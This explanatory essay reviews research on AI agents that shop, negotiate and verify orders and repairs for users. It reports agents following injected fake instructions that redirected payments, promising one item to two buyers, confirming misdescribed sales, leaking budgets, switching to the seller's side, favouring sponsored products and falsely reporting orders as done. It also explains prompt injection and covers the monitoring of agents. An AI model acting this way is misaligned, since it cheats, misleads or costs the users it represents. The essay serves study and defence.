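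*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market that researchers at Microsoft built to study how customers' agents choose. Every customer and every business had an agent. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or contractors. Each customer wanted one to three items or services and one or two other features, such as outdoor seating or a background-checked crew. The customer's agent searched a directory, questioned businesses, received offers and paid for one.

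The researchers scored each purchase as V × F − P. V is what meeting the need was worth to the customer, F is 1 if the purchase met every requirement and 0 if it didn't, and P is the price. They set V at twice the average price of the items. If an order cost $20 on average, a customer who paid $18 gained $22 if the order met every requirement and lost $18 if it didn't.

When the researchers gave the agents the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents that had to search did worse, and longer lists of results made their choices worse. In the restaurant market, going from 3 results to 100 reduced customers' total gain by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (run with minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

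Agents on every model also favoured the first offer they received, accepting it 60 to 100% of the time and rarely choosing the third, so a business could gain more by replying quickly than by charging less. An assistant getting quotes from three repair firms could avoid much of this bias by having ordinary software collect all three before the model reads any.

Some businesses in the market tried to manipulate the agents by filling their descriptions with fake awards, invented reviews, alarming claims about competitors, and text that imitated system instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. GPT-4o and two smaller models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B, were much more vulnerable, and the fake instructions often redirected all three models' payments to the manipulator. These models are more than a year old, so the experiment is better evidence that resistance varies between models than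 of how well current assistants resist manipulation.

None of the customers' agents had a reason to favour a business. Bansal and colleagues attribute the customers' losses to agents' mistakes rather than to conflicting incentives, so even a perfectly loyal assistant can get its user a bad deal.

### Bargaining between unequal models

A business can afford to run a stronger model than many of its customers use. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, measured how this affects prices. Pairs of agents negotiated over 50 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses. Both agents were given the retail price, but only the buyer's agent was given the budget and only the seller's agent was given the wholesale cost, which GPT-4o had estimated. Nine models played both roles, with budgets from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the wholesale cost.

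The seller's model affected the average discount more than the buyer's. Changing the buyer's model moved the discount by at most 2.6 percentage points when GPT-3.5 was the seller, while changing the seller's model moved it by up to 14.9 points when GPT-3.5 was the buyer. Users can choose only their own assistant, and the business chooses the model with the larger effect.

When DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators, was the seller, weak buyers paid 1 to 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did as the buyer. The average payment across these 39 negotiations was about $1.4 million, so the result mostly reflects house sales and is a poor guide to haggling over a $120 repair.

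The same buyers' agents sometimes agreed to prices above their budgets, in from 0.36% of cases for GPT-4o-mini to 11.76% for Qwen2.5-7B. No agent did this when the budget covered the retail price. The risk was greatest for users who had too little money for the product, whose agents should have walked away. A payment system that blocks charges above $220 is therefore stronger protection than an instruction to stay under that amount.

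Generous budgets caused a different problem. Agents with more to spend tended to accept the first price within budget, and average discounts were almost nine percentage points smaller with the largest budgets than with the smallest. Some of this gap may be automatic, because a buyer whose budget is below the retail price needs a discount to close any deal. But several models paid more than the retail price. In the conversations the researchers examined, this often happened after the seller's agent asked for the budget and the buyer's agent revealed it, despite an instruction not to unless necessary.

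For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025 about which belongings they wanted to sell and what they wanted to buy. It then negotiated for each of them with a $100 budget, and nobody could intervene once trading began. The Claude agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees met to exchange the goods.

Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel. In two runs, including the one that led to real exchanges, Claude Opus 4.5 represented everyone. In the other two, each person had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20, so each difference was 12 or 13%. One broken folding bike sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

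That is a much larger handicap for weak buyers than Zhu and colleagues found. One plausible reason is that a used bike has no published retail price to limit the bargaining. If so, a user with a weak assistant risks less when ordering a pump at a listed price than when asking a repair firm for a quote.

People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, mostly didn't notice the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, and people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A user's satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that an assistant bargained well. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no statistically significant difference to prices.

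The participants were colleagues who volunteered, and Anthropic notes that it didn't make the market especially competitive or adversarial. Anthropic also sells both models and charges more for the stronger one, so it gains if customers conclude the stronger one is worth having.

### Promising one item to two buyers

In *BazaarBench*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for dishonest and careless dealing in a simulated market for second-hand goods. They first ran three markets, each with 100 agents that both bought and sold, for 30 simulated days. They then made copies of each market, and in each copy they put a tested model in charge of 20 of the agents for another seven days. Testing five models with three sets of instructions in all three markets gave 45 seven-day runs.

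The ordinary instructions told agents to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Agents on all five models still tried to promise a single item to more than one buyer. In one run, a GPT-5.5 agent with one tablet promised it to two people. The simulated platform made this easy because it didn't reserve an item when a seller accepted an offer. A large retailer's software normally reserves items, but a small repair firm with a loosely kept calendar could promise two customers the same Wednesday morning.

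The second set of instructions added sales and purchase targets with deadlines, as a shop might. Attempts to promise an item twice rose from 71 to 107 across the five models. The agents also made about a third more deals, so the rate rose less sharply, from about 4.9 to 5.6 attempts per 100 deals.

In the third set, the researchers told the agents to get money out of other traders, for example by listing goods they didn't have or overstating an item's condition. The table shows the share of tested sellers' agreed deals that both sides confirmed as complete even though the item was unavailable or worse than described.

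| Model | Ordinary instructions | Told to exploit others |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.1% | 16.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.9% | 55.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 15.2% | 16.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 17.5% | 31.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 19.7% | 41.4% |
| All five | 15.4% | 33.4% |

A dishonest business would therefore get much more help from some models than from others. The 15.4% also matters to users who deal only with honest businesses, because it comes from sellers instructed to be truthful.

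Cheating raised the tested agents' average earnings from $20 to $33 a week. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the earnings, assuming that any buyer who inspected a missing or misdescribed item before confirming the deal would have refused it. The averages fell to $17.65 and $18.18, respectively, so inspection would have removed nearly all the profit from cheating. In this market, buyers could inspect items when they met the seller but not when the seller shipped the goods, as a retailer would ship the pump.

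Simulations leave out much of what restrains a real business. BazaarBench has no physical exchange of goods and no way to resolve a dispute, and the agents in Magentic Marketplace don't learn from earlier purchases. A real retailer that sells a pump it doesn't have may owe a refund, lose the payment in a card dispute, break consumer law, lose repeat business, and damage its reputation. These pressures work best against false statements, which leave a written record. They do less about selective disclosure, which is often legal, and they don't stop a business from bargaining hard.

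Real businesses also have reasons to exploit assistants that don't apply to simulated traders. Anthropic expects that companies may learn to design offers that attract AI agents without making customers better off, much as online shops have learned to hold human attention. The experiments may therefore overestimate how often an established retailer would cheat and underestimate how skilfully it would persuade.

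### When the user's assistant changes sides

A customer's assistant can also start arguing for the business without being attacked. Salesforce, which sells agents to businesses, gives an invented example of a customer returning shoes that don't fit. The customer's agent asks for a full refund, and the shop's agent mentions a 15% restocking fee. The customer's agent calls the fee reasonable, then suggests that the customer keep the shoes and that the shop charge more. Adam Earle, who leads the research, says this happens because models are trained to be helpful and agreeable, so two of them keep agreeing with each other.

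Salesforce researchers use the term "echoing" for cases where an agent abandons its assigned role and takes on the other side's. *Echoing* (Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues, 2025) looked for this in more than 2,500 conversations about hotel bookings, car sales and business supplies. The study used a separate model, GPT-4o, to judge whether either agent had changed roles in each completed conversation. Its judgments matched those of human reviewers in 91.1% of the 150 conversations they checked.

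Echoing occurred in 5 to 70% of conversations, depending on the customer's model. Rates across the three kinds of sale were 64 to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2 to 10% for GPT-5. Customers' agents changed roles more often than sellers' agents, possibly because training data contain more examples of AI speaking for a business. Models that reasoned before replying echoed only slightly less often (32.8%) than models that didn't (37.7%), and more reasoning didn't reduce the rate further.

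Measuring success by completed transactions, as is usual, would miss this problem. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed transaction, and the researchers looked for echoing only among those. An assistant that has started arguing for the hotel still books a room, perhaps on worse terms. Fan and colleagues found something similar with newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.6 Flash. In 99 of the 861 runs that lost marks, the market ended in the same state as in a run with full marks, so the error was visible only in the steps the agent took.

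Telling the agent that it represented only the customer and wasn't responsible for the hotel's revenue didn't eliminate echoing. Requiring it to state its role in a separate field of every reply worked better, cutting the rate to 9%. But the researchers tested this only on GPT and Claude models, because the Gemini models, which included the worst performer, couldn't combine that format with their tools. Echoing began around the eighth turn on average, so an assistant is probably safer with a short exchange about part number, price and date than with a long, friendly conversation.

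### Messages that contain instructions

A language model receives the user's request and the repair firm's reply as text in the same input. Developers can label which part came from whom, and they train models to respect the labels, but this separates the two less strictly than a program is separated from its data. If the reply contains a sentence that looks like a command to the assistant, the model may therefore follow it. Security researchers call this prompt injection. The fake instructions in Magentic Marketplace were an example, and agent cards can also contain such instructions.

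The assistant should treat everything a business agent sends as information about what that business claims or wants. Only the user can give the assistant orders, within the limits set by its maker. If the retailer's agent writes that the assistant must pay a $10 handling fee before continuing, the assistant should treat this as a request for $10 and check it against what the user authorised. The same applies if the message claims to come from the user, the assistant's maker or an emergency system, since the retailer's agent could write any of those names.

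The assistant can still act on some of the repair firm's requests. It should give the firm the apartment number because the booking requires it. The firm might also ask the user to turn off the water before the technician arrives. That is probably good advice, and the assistant can pass it on as coming from the firm. A request to send the user's other repair quotes serves only the firm, so the assistant should refuse.

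Some models follow this rule much better than others, and no experiment described here found one that always does. Developers can limit the damage by extracting only a few fields, such as price and date, from a business's messages and by enforcing the spending limit in separate software. A persuasive message can still lead the assistant to choose the wrong pump, but it can't raise the $220 limit.

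### What to tell the other side

The assistant has to disclose some information to get anything done. The retailer needs the part number, the address and the delivery deadline. The assistant can also safely give the retailer a limit of $85, because that is the listed price. The repair firm needs the fault, the address and the times when someone will be home. It doesn't need to know that $135 remains in the budget, and if the firm's agent learned this, it would have little reason to charge $120.

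It is harder for the assistant to judge which reasons to share than which numbers. It should explain that the part arrives on Tuesday, so that the firm's agent doesn't schedule the visit before then, and this reveals little about what the user would pay. If the assistant adds that guests are coming on Thursday and the kitchen is unusable, the firm learns that the user is desperate.

An agent may give away a consumer's maximum price without stating it. In *When Agents Shop for You*, Alavi and Nozari (2026) had an AI agent shop for headphones for imaginary consumers whose maximum prices ranged from $50 to $500. In half of the 720 conversations, the agent had a description of the consumer, such as a consultant who takes long flights, but no budget. In the other half, it had only a budget and an order to keep it confidential. A second model read each conversation and estimated the most the consumer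 would pay.

For every $1.00 increase in the true maximum, the estimates rose by an average of $1.00 with the descriptions but only $0.21 with the confidential budgets. The average error was $48 with descriptions and $92 with budgets. Removing every mention of the consumer's job, lifestyle and possessions from the conversations made little difference, since the estimates still rose by $0.93 per dollar. The agent had revealed the consumer's price range through the features it asked about and the price differences it hesitated over.

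Alavi and Nozari wrote the descriptions to suggest particular price levels, and real people's lives predict their spending less clearly. Their comparison still suggests that an assistant with a long memory of its user bargains at a disadvantage, however discreet it is. They propose routing requests through an intermediary that hides who is asking, rotating between different consumer profiles, or pooling many shoppers' requests. Each option reduces personalisation, but that matters little for a dishwasher drain pump, because the agent buying it needs only a part number and a price limit.

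### Who pays the assistant's maker

The user's own coordinating assistant has the same problem. The user is its principal, but the company that built it may earn money from the businesses it deals with. Suppose one retailer sells the pump for $92 and pays that company a 5% commission, while another sells it for $85 and pays nothing. Choosing the first retailer earns the company $4.60 and costs the user an extra $7. The user would probably never find out, because they would still receive the pump they asked for.

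OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in February 2026, for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI promises that "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". It labels ads as sponsored and displays them separately from the answer. It chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, past chats and past reactions to ads, but gives advertisers only aggregate figures such as the number of clicks. Users can avoid ads by paying for a higher plan or accepting fewer free messages. OpenAI argues that ads pay for wider access to better models, which benefits people who can't afford a subscription.

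OpenAI expanded the programme quickly, announcing pilots in eight more countries by May. Hale (2026) reports in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that OpenAI opened ChatGPT's ads to Amazon's advertisers in September. By then, Amazon had asked that OpenAI's bots stay out of its own store.

OpenAI's promise covers ads beside an answer but doesn't address purchases made by an agent. A "sponsored" label helps a person reading a list of options, but if the assistant picks the retailer and reports only that it ordered the pump, the user sees neither the list nor the label. The policy also includes nothing about commissions on sales.

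An assistant that favours partners can be hard to tell apart from one that uses better data. *ChatGPT Shopping Results Lean Hard On Product Feeds* (Southern, 2026) reports that ChatGPT's shopping results increasingly come from sources with integrated product feeds, files in which shops list their current prices and stock. An assistant has a good reason to prefer a shop whose prices it can confirm, but a small parts dealer without a feed may drop out of the results even if it has the cheapest pump.

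Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* commits to a rule that users, not advertisers, should initiate Claude's dealings with other companies. This removes one source of bias. Google and Meta, which also make assistants that shop, earn most of their revenue from advertising. But Anthropic also has shops as customers. Its *Claude for commerce* offers them a blueprint for their own agents and promises "Bigger baskets on your storefront". A user's Claude could end up negotiating with a shop's Claude. Each would follow its own side's instructions, but Anthropic gains when either side buys more of its service.

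Critics doubt that promises are enough. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested models in situations where the company's interest conflicted with the user's, and most of the models put the company first in several of them. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended a sponsored product that cost almost twice as much in 83% of cases, and GPT-5.1 interrupted a purchase with sponsored alternatives in 94%. The results show that models would often comply if a company set up its assistant to put its own interests first, but not that any company has done so, because the researchers created the conflicts for the test.

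Users might not notice it either. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn’t notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, warn that chatbots can influence purchases through undisclosed, personalised advertising, and many participants in their research said that the AI had affected their decisions. OpenAI's ads are separate and labelled, unlike those Tang and Shin describe, but the warning still weakens one piece of the company's evidence. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that its ads had not affected measures of consumer trust, but trust would also stay high if people failed to notice worse advice, just as Haiku's users failed to notice worse deals.

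In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights wants regulators to require independent audits of AI advertising and a strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and the teams that train models to behave well. For errands, an audit could be fairly simple. The auditor would send the same pump order through an assistant many times, vary which retailer pays the assistant's maker, and check whether the assistant favours the retailer that pays. A single user can't run that test, but can ask the assistant to list the offers it rejected, with their prices, and compare a few of them with the retailers' websites.

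## Verification: how to tell that an order or a repair was really done

A loyal assistant that has picked an honest retailer still has to find out what matters to the user, which is whether a pump is on its way to the house. The retailer's agent may write "your order is confirmed" when the retailer's database has no record of the order, and the database may have a record of the order when no pump is on its way.

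An agent can claim to have placed an order that isn't in the database, and the database can list an order for a pump that the warehouse no longer has. An agent can also report that an order failed when it went through, because the connection broke just after the agent placed it.

### Four grades of evidence

| Evidence | Example | Who or what would have to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's word | "Your order is confirmed, number 48213" | The retailer's agent |
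| The business's own record | The assistant looks up order 48213 and finds the pump, the address and today's date | The retailer's order system |
| A record held by someone else | The carrier has scanned a parcel from the retailer | The carrier, or whoever labelled the parcel |
| Observation | The user reads the part number off the pump | The user, or a sensor in the home |

An order number given only in the agent's message is weak evidence that the order was placed, because a model can invent a plausible number or repeat one from an earlier order. It is stronger evidence if the assistant finds the number on the retailer's order page and the item, address and date match. Asking the agent to look it up doesn't help much, because the answer comes back through the same model.

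Evidence of an outcome is independent if it doesn't come from the agent being checked and wouldn't repeat that agent's error. The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose the retailer's agent enters the user's old address. The order system stores it, and the confirmation email and shipping label repeat it. The carrier then delivers to the wrong house and accurately records the delivery. These records all agree because they rely on the same wrong address. Only a comparison with the address the user originally gave would expose the mistake.

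The table ranks evidence by how hard it is for a mistaken or dishonest agent to corrupt, not by how much it covers. A bank's record of an $85 payment is more independent than the retailer's database, but it doesn't show what the user bought. A user can see that the dishwasher drains, but not which pump is inside.

### Choosing how to monitor

Tomašev and colleagues distinguish monitoring the outcome, or examining the finished result, from monitoring the process, or following the steps and methods used to reach it. Process monitoring takes more resources, but they consider it essential for long or critical tasks. Baek and colleagues similarly argue that an agent's final output can look fine even when the agent has sent private data to the wrong person, so their judges examined the agent's actions as well as its closing message. A coordinating assistant can monitor its own sub-agents this way,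 but for the retailer's agent it can check only the outcome and a few milestones visible from outside, such as the carrier's first scan.

The assistant can also monitor the other agent directly, by asking for its status, or indirectly, by looking for the effects of that agent's work somewhere both of them can see. The DeepMind paper describes indirect monitoring as lighter but possibly less precise. That is probably right for following progress, but indirect monitoring is often better at catching a false report of success, because evidence such as a carrier's scan never passes through the retailer's agent.

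Direct monitoring can use polling, where the assistant checks the status at intervals, or notifications, such as the order updates that Stripe documents. Notifications save effort, but silence could mean that nothing has changed, that the retailer's server failed to send a message, or that there was never an order. A sensible compromise is to wait for notifications but look up the order if no dispatch message has arrived by a set time.

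The repair firm's agent may pass the visit to a subcontractor's agent. The assistant has no agreement with the subcontractor, and the firm may prefer not to reveal who its suppliers are. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the firm's agent monitor the subcontractor's agent, sign a summary of the results, and send it to the assistant with its own report. The assistant then checks the firm's own work and the signed evidence that the firm checked the subcontractor's work.

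This makes it possible to trace a bad report to its source, but if the firm's agent signs whatever it receives, a false "technician dispatched" will reach the assistant with a valid signature. The researchers acknowledge that the scheme works only if the assistant can trust the firm's ability to check, and they suggest having a third party certify that ability. The dishwasher repair is simpler to verify because it happens in the user's kitchen, where the user can see whether anyone came.

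They also discuss zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic method a business could use to show that its software ran a computation correctly without revealing the data. A retailer might one day use such a proof to show that an order is in its database while keeping other customers' orders private, though the proof wouldn't show that the box contains a pump.

A useful rule for errands is that an agent should hand off a task only if someone can check the result precisely, and should keep splitting a task until each piece meets that condition. "Fix the dishwasher" is a poor handoff. "Diagnose the fault and report it", "fit this pump" and "run a full cycle before leaving" are better, though one part of the repair is hard to split this way.

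### The pump order, from "accepted" to "correct part"

Suppose the assistant orders the pump on Friday for delivery on Tuesday afternoon, and the technician is due on Wednesday morning. The repair firm lets the user move the visit for free until noon on Tuesday, and charges the $60 call-out fee after that.

| Step | Evidence | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The order appears in the retailer's system with the right item, address and date | Whether the warehouse has the pump |
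| Paid | The user's bank lists a charge of $85 | What the charge was for |
| Shipped | The carrier has scanned the parcel | What is in the parcel |
| Delivered | The carrier has recorded a delivery, perhaps with a photograph | Whether the user has the parcel |
| Correct part | The user compares the number on the pump with the order | Whether the pump works |

A "completed" checkout under the Agentic Commerce Protocol covers only the first two rows of the table. Some of the evidence listed there is also easy to confuse with a weaker version. A bank may list a pending charge that the retailer never collects. A tracking number usually exists as soon as the retailer prints a label, so the assistant should wait for the carrier's first scan, which shows that somebody handed over a parcel.

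Evidence for the first four steps can't replace evidence about the last one, because all four can go smoothly with the wrong pump.

To estimate how much the carrier's scan adds, take the agent from the earlier calculation, which reports 45% of its failures as successes and whose "done" is true with a probability of 0.93 (0.926 before rounding). Suppose that by Monday evening the carrier has a scan for 98% of real orders and for 5% of orders falsely reported as done, for instance because the agent gave the tracking number of an earlier parcel. Both percentages are invented. Out of 1,000 reports of "done", the assistant would find the following.

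| | Scan found | No scan |
|---|---|---|
| The order is real | 907 | 19 |
| The order is false | 4 | 70 |
| Chance that the order is real | 0.996 | 0.21 |

The agent's claim is almost certainly true if the assistant finds the scan and probably false if it doesn't, even though the claim was quite credible to begin with. Failing to find a record can therefore change the assistant's belief more than finding one, which only confirms what it already had good reason to believe.

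This depends on checking at the right time. On Saturday morning, perhaps only 10% of real orders have a scan. If the assistant finds no scan then, the chance that the order is real falls only from 0.93 to 0.92, so an assistant that cancelled every order without a scan on Saturday would cancel many real ones.

The assistant also can't repeat the calculation with every message that mentions the parcel. The retailer's shipping email adds almost nothing if it displays the carrier's tracking data and the assistant has already checked the carrier's page.

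### When a check is worth making

Every check costs something, if only a little computing time, and some take the user's attention. A check is worth making when

chance of failure × loss the check could still avoid × chance that the check detects the failure

is greater than the cost of the check. For the carrier's scan, the chance that the order is false is 0.074, the avoidable loss is the $60 call-out fee, and the scan is missing for 95% of false orders. The check is worth 0.074 × $60 × 0.95, or about $4.20. An automatic lookup costs far less than that. A 15-minute phone call by a user who values an hour at $20 costs $5, so it wouldn't be worth making.

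Of these terms, the avoidable loss changes fastest. Until noon on Tuesday, the assistant can respond to a missing scan by moving the technician's visit. After that, noticing the missing scan saves nothing, because the user owes the fee either way. The carrier's record of delivery on Tuesday afternoon is better evidence than Monday's scan, but it comes too late to avoid the fee. An assistant could avoid this problem by leaving a free day between delivery and repair, though the user would have to wash up by hand for another day.

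The formula leaves out false alarms. In the example, 19 in 1,000 reports of "done" concern real orders that have no scan yet. If the assistant buys another pump whenever a scan is missing, without checking further, and the user can't return the spare, these false alarms cost an average of 0.019 × $85, or about $1.60 per errand. That reduces the value of the check to about $2.60. The assistant should therefore respond to a missing scan by first trying a different check, such as looking up the order on the retailer's site or calling someone at the shop.

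Once the scan has appeared, checking again whether the order exists adds little. The remaining chance of failure is 0.4%, so another equally good check would be worth about 23 cents. But the chance of a wrong part hasn't changed. If 3% of parcels contain the wrong pump, and the user has left that day free, asking them to open the box and read out the part number is worth about $1.70 and takes about a minute of their time, valued at 33 cents.

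### Why a repair is harder to check

Calling a dishwasher repair "done" can involve four claims: the technician came, the technician fitted the new pump, the dishwasher works, and the repair was needed. Some of these can be true while others are false. A technician might get the dishwasher working by cleaning the old pump, but leave the new one in the van and bill for fitting it. Or the fault might be a blocked hose, which the technician clears while fitting a pump the machine didn't need, so that everything the user can see suggests a good repair.

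Economists call such a service a credence good. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2017), a survey of experiments, defines it as one where the buyer can't tell what quality best fits their need, but the seller can find out by making a diagnosis. Often the buyer still can't judge after the service is done. The drain pump itself is easier to check, because the user can compare its part number with the one on the order.

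The survey distinguishes three kinds of bad service. Overprovision is doing more than the problem requires, such as replacing a dishwasher's pump when the hose was blocked. Underprovision is doing too little, so that the customer pays and the dishwasher still doesn't drain. Overcharging is billing for more than the seller did, such as two hours for one hour's work. The owner would quickly notice underprovision but would probably miss the other two.

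### What happened when researchers planted the faults

To find out how often repairers do these things, researchers need to know the true fault, so some have caused the fault themselves.

In a study by Schneider (2012), which Kerschbamer and Sutter describe, an undercover researcher took a car to garages 91 times. The car had a loose battery cable, too little coolant and a missing tail-light. Each time, the researcher asked for a thorough inspection, a recommendation and a price. The mechanics did work the car didn't need on about 30% of visits, and they missed at least one planted defect on about 80%.

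Schneider also tested whether the prospect of repeat business kept garages honest. On some visits, the researcher gave a nearby address and mentioned looking for a regular mechanic. On others, the researcher filled the back of the car with moving boxes, as if about to move away. The supposed regular customer paid a lower diagnosis fee ($37.70 on average, compared with $59.75), but the diagnoses were no better and the repair prices were no different. An assistant's maker could offer a garage far more repeat business than one motorist can, but this result is a reason to doubt that the garage would give better diagnoses in return.

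Some of those mechanics may have been bad at finding faults. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter largely ruled out that explanation in an experiment they published in 2016. They disabled a memory module in otherwise working computers, which produced a clear error message on the screen, and took the computers to 61 repair shops in Austria. At some shops the customer asked for a receipt, and at others the customer also said that an insurer would pay.

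In the University of Cologne's *Insurance causes costs of services to rise* (2016), the shops fixed 58 of the 61 computers. The average price was €70.17 without insurance and €128.68 with it. Five of the insured customers got useless extra repairs, at an average total of just over €200. The 27 shops that listed their hours on the invoice recorded an average of 33 minutes for uninsured customers and 61 minutes for insured ones, for a repair that normally takes half an hour at most. Most of a separate group of 15 shops, when asked to explain the difference, chose the answer that insured customers worry less about the price.

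These shops found the fault much more often than Schneider's garages did, and they did no unnecessary work for customers who paid their own bills. But a customer who only checked that the computer worked would have accepted the results at 58 shops, including all five that did useless repairs. The researchers detected the problems because they already knew the fault and had their university's IT department inspect every machine afterwards. A similar inspection of a dishwasher could cost about as much as the $120 repair.

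A repair firm could see a customer's AI assistant much as these shops saw an insurer, as a sign that no one who cares about the bill will read it. This is only a guess, because the experiments predate such assistants. An assistant would still be prudent to get a price before mentioning a warranty or insurance, and to tell the firm that it compares invoices with usual repair times.

Kerschbamer and Sutter report on 348 undercover taxi rides in Athens, on which passengers carried GPS loggers. Drivers overcharged foreign passengers on 23% of trips and Greek ones on 6%, and they took longer routes with passengers who said they didn't know the city. Both problems were easy to measure because the loggers recorded the route without relying on the driver, and the official tariff gave the correct fare. A customer's phone can collect similar independent evidence when a service leaves a trace like this,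 but a dishwasher repair leaves fewer traces.

### Evidence from a repair

The assistant can ask the firm for some evidence in advance and the user for the rest.

| Evidence | What it supports | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A full wash before the technician leaves | The machine works | It also works if the technician only cleared a blockage |
| Photographs of the work | The technician fitted the part | They may show another machine or an earlier job |
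| The old pump | The technician removed a part | It may come from another machine, or may still have worked |
| An itemised invoice | The bill matches the agreed work | The firm wrote it |
| A check a week later | The repair lasted | A new fault may have a different cause |

A test run is the best of these checks for the effort it takes. It should be a full cycle, since a pump that is about to fail may still get through a short rinse. Some dishwashers also store error codes, which the user can read before and after the repair visit.

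Car owners often ask to see the old part, but Kerschbamer and Sutter point out that a garage can show them a part from somebody else's car. The user in the dishwasher errand can do a stronger test because they bought the new pump and have it before the visit. They can write a mark on the pump and ask for a photograph of it in place. An old or borrowed photograph won't show the mark. This takes a minute and gives good evidence that the technician fitted the part, but no evidence that the old pump had failed.

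The invoice is the firm's own claim in more detail, as the computer shops showed. It becomes useful when compared with something else, which is dull work that suits an assistant well. The assistant can check the invoice against the quote, the usual time for the job, or the times the user saw the technician arrive and leave.

The check a week later must happen before the customer's time to dispute the work runs out. Tomašev and colleagues describe arrangements in which a neutral party holds the payment and a task counts as successful unless the customer challenges it within a set period. Ordinary guarantees have a similar cut-off, so asking on day eight about a seven-day guarantee is too late. Even a check made in time may be inconclusive, because a machine can stop draining again for a reason unrelated to the repair.

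None of this evidence shows that the repair was needed. The best time to question that is before the work starts. If the assistant orders the diagnosis as a separate task, it can ask what the technician tested and how the results would have differed if the hose were blocked. A dishonest technician can still answer convincingly. Pooled data might help more. If one firm replaces the pump in nine out of ten machines that don't drain, and its competitors replace it in four out of ten, the firm is probably replacing some good pumps, unless it attracts unusually worn machines.

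In *On the value of second opinions*, Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2021) ran another field experiment with computer repairs. Showing a shop another expert's opinion neither increased the share of successful repairs nor lowered the average price. The experiment tested the effect on the shop's behaviour, so a second opinion might still help a user decide whether to go ahead with a repair. Online ratings look more promising. *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices* (2023) reports that ratings helped to identify shops that did appropriate work at reasonable prices, especially on platforms that filter out untrustworthy reviews.

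Experiments also bear on whether to demand proof of the work or proof of the result. Kerschbamer and Sutter describe a 2011 laboratory market in which 936 participants played buyers and sellers of a service that only the seller could judge. In one version, sellers could charge only for the service they had delivered, as if the buyer could inspect every part. In another, sellers had to deliver a service good enough to solve the buyer's problem. The market achieved 18% of the possible gains with neither rule, 16% with proof of the work, and 84% with a guaranteed result. The pattern was the same when 96 car mechanics later played the sellers, although they were more inclined than students to do unnecessary work.

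A laboratory game is very unlike a real repair, and guaranteeing the result doesn't stop a firm from replacing a good pump. But the difference seen in the game is large enough to affect what the assistant asks for. If a firm will agree to only one condition, a promise to come back free of charge if the machine doesn't complete a full cycle is probably more useful than a set of photographs.

### Does a second model make an independent checker?

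A shortcut is to have a model from another company read the evidence and judge whether the job is done. The model judges in Advani's tests did poorly at this, but several different models might do better together. If two checkers each miss 10% of false claims, and their mistakes are independent, only 1% of false claims will get past both.

Models tend to make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked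 an answer as correct whenever it would have made the same mistake.

More recent models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93% of the time, but they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Across all six leading models in the study, the average correlation between errors was 0.42 for models from different companies and 0.40 for Google's own models, so changing supplier made little difference. With a correlation of 0.42, the two checkers that each miss 10% of false claims would both miss 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.42 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 4.8%, which is nearly five times the 1% expected if their errors were independent.

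Adding more models runs into the same limit. If k judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent judges. Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Their average error correlation was 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, although independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. The best single judge did about as well as the whole panel or better. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and people disagreed about many of the sentences, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

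That excuse applies less to questions about the law. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though on 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right.

These results count against one method that Tomašev and colleagues suggest, in which several agents vote on whether a task is complete and those in the majority earn a reward. If the agents share a blind spot, this method will reward them for agreeing on a mistake.

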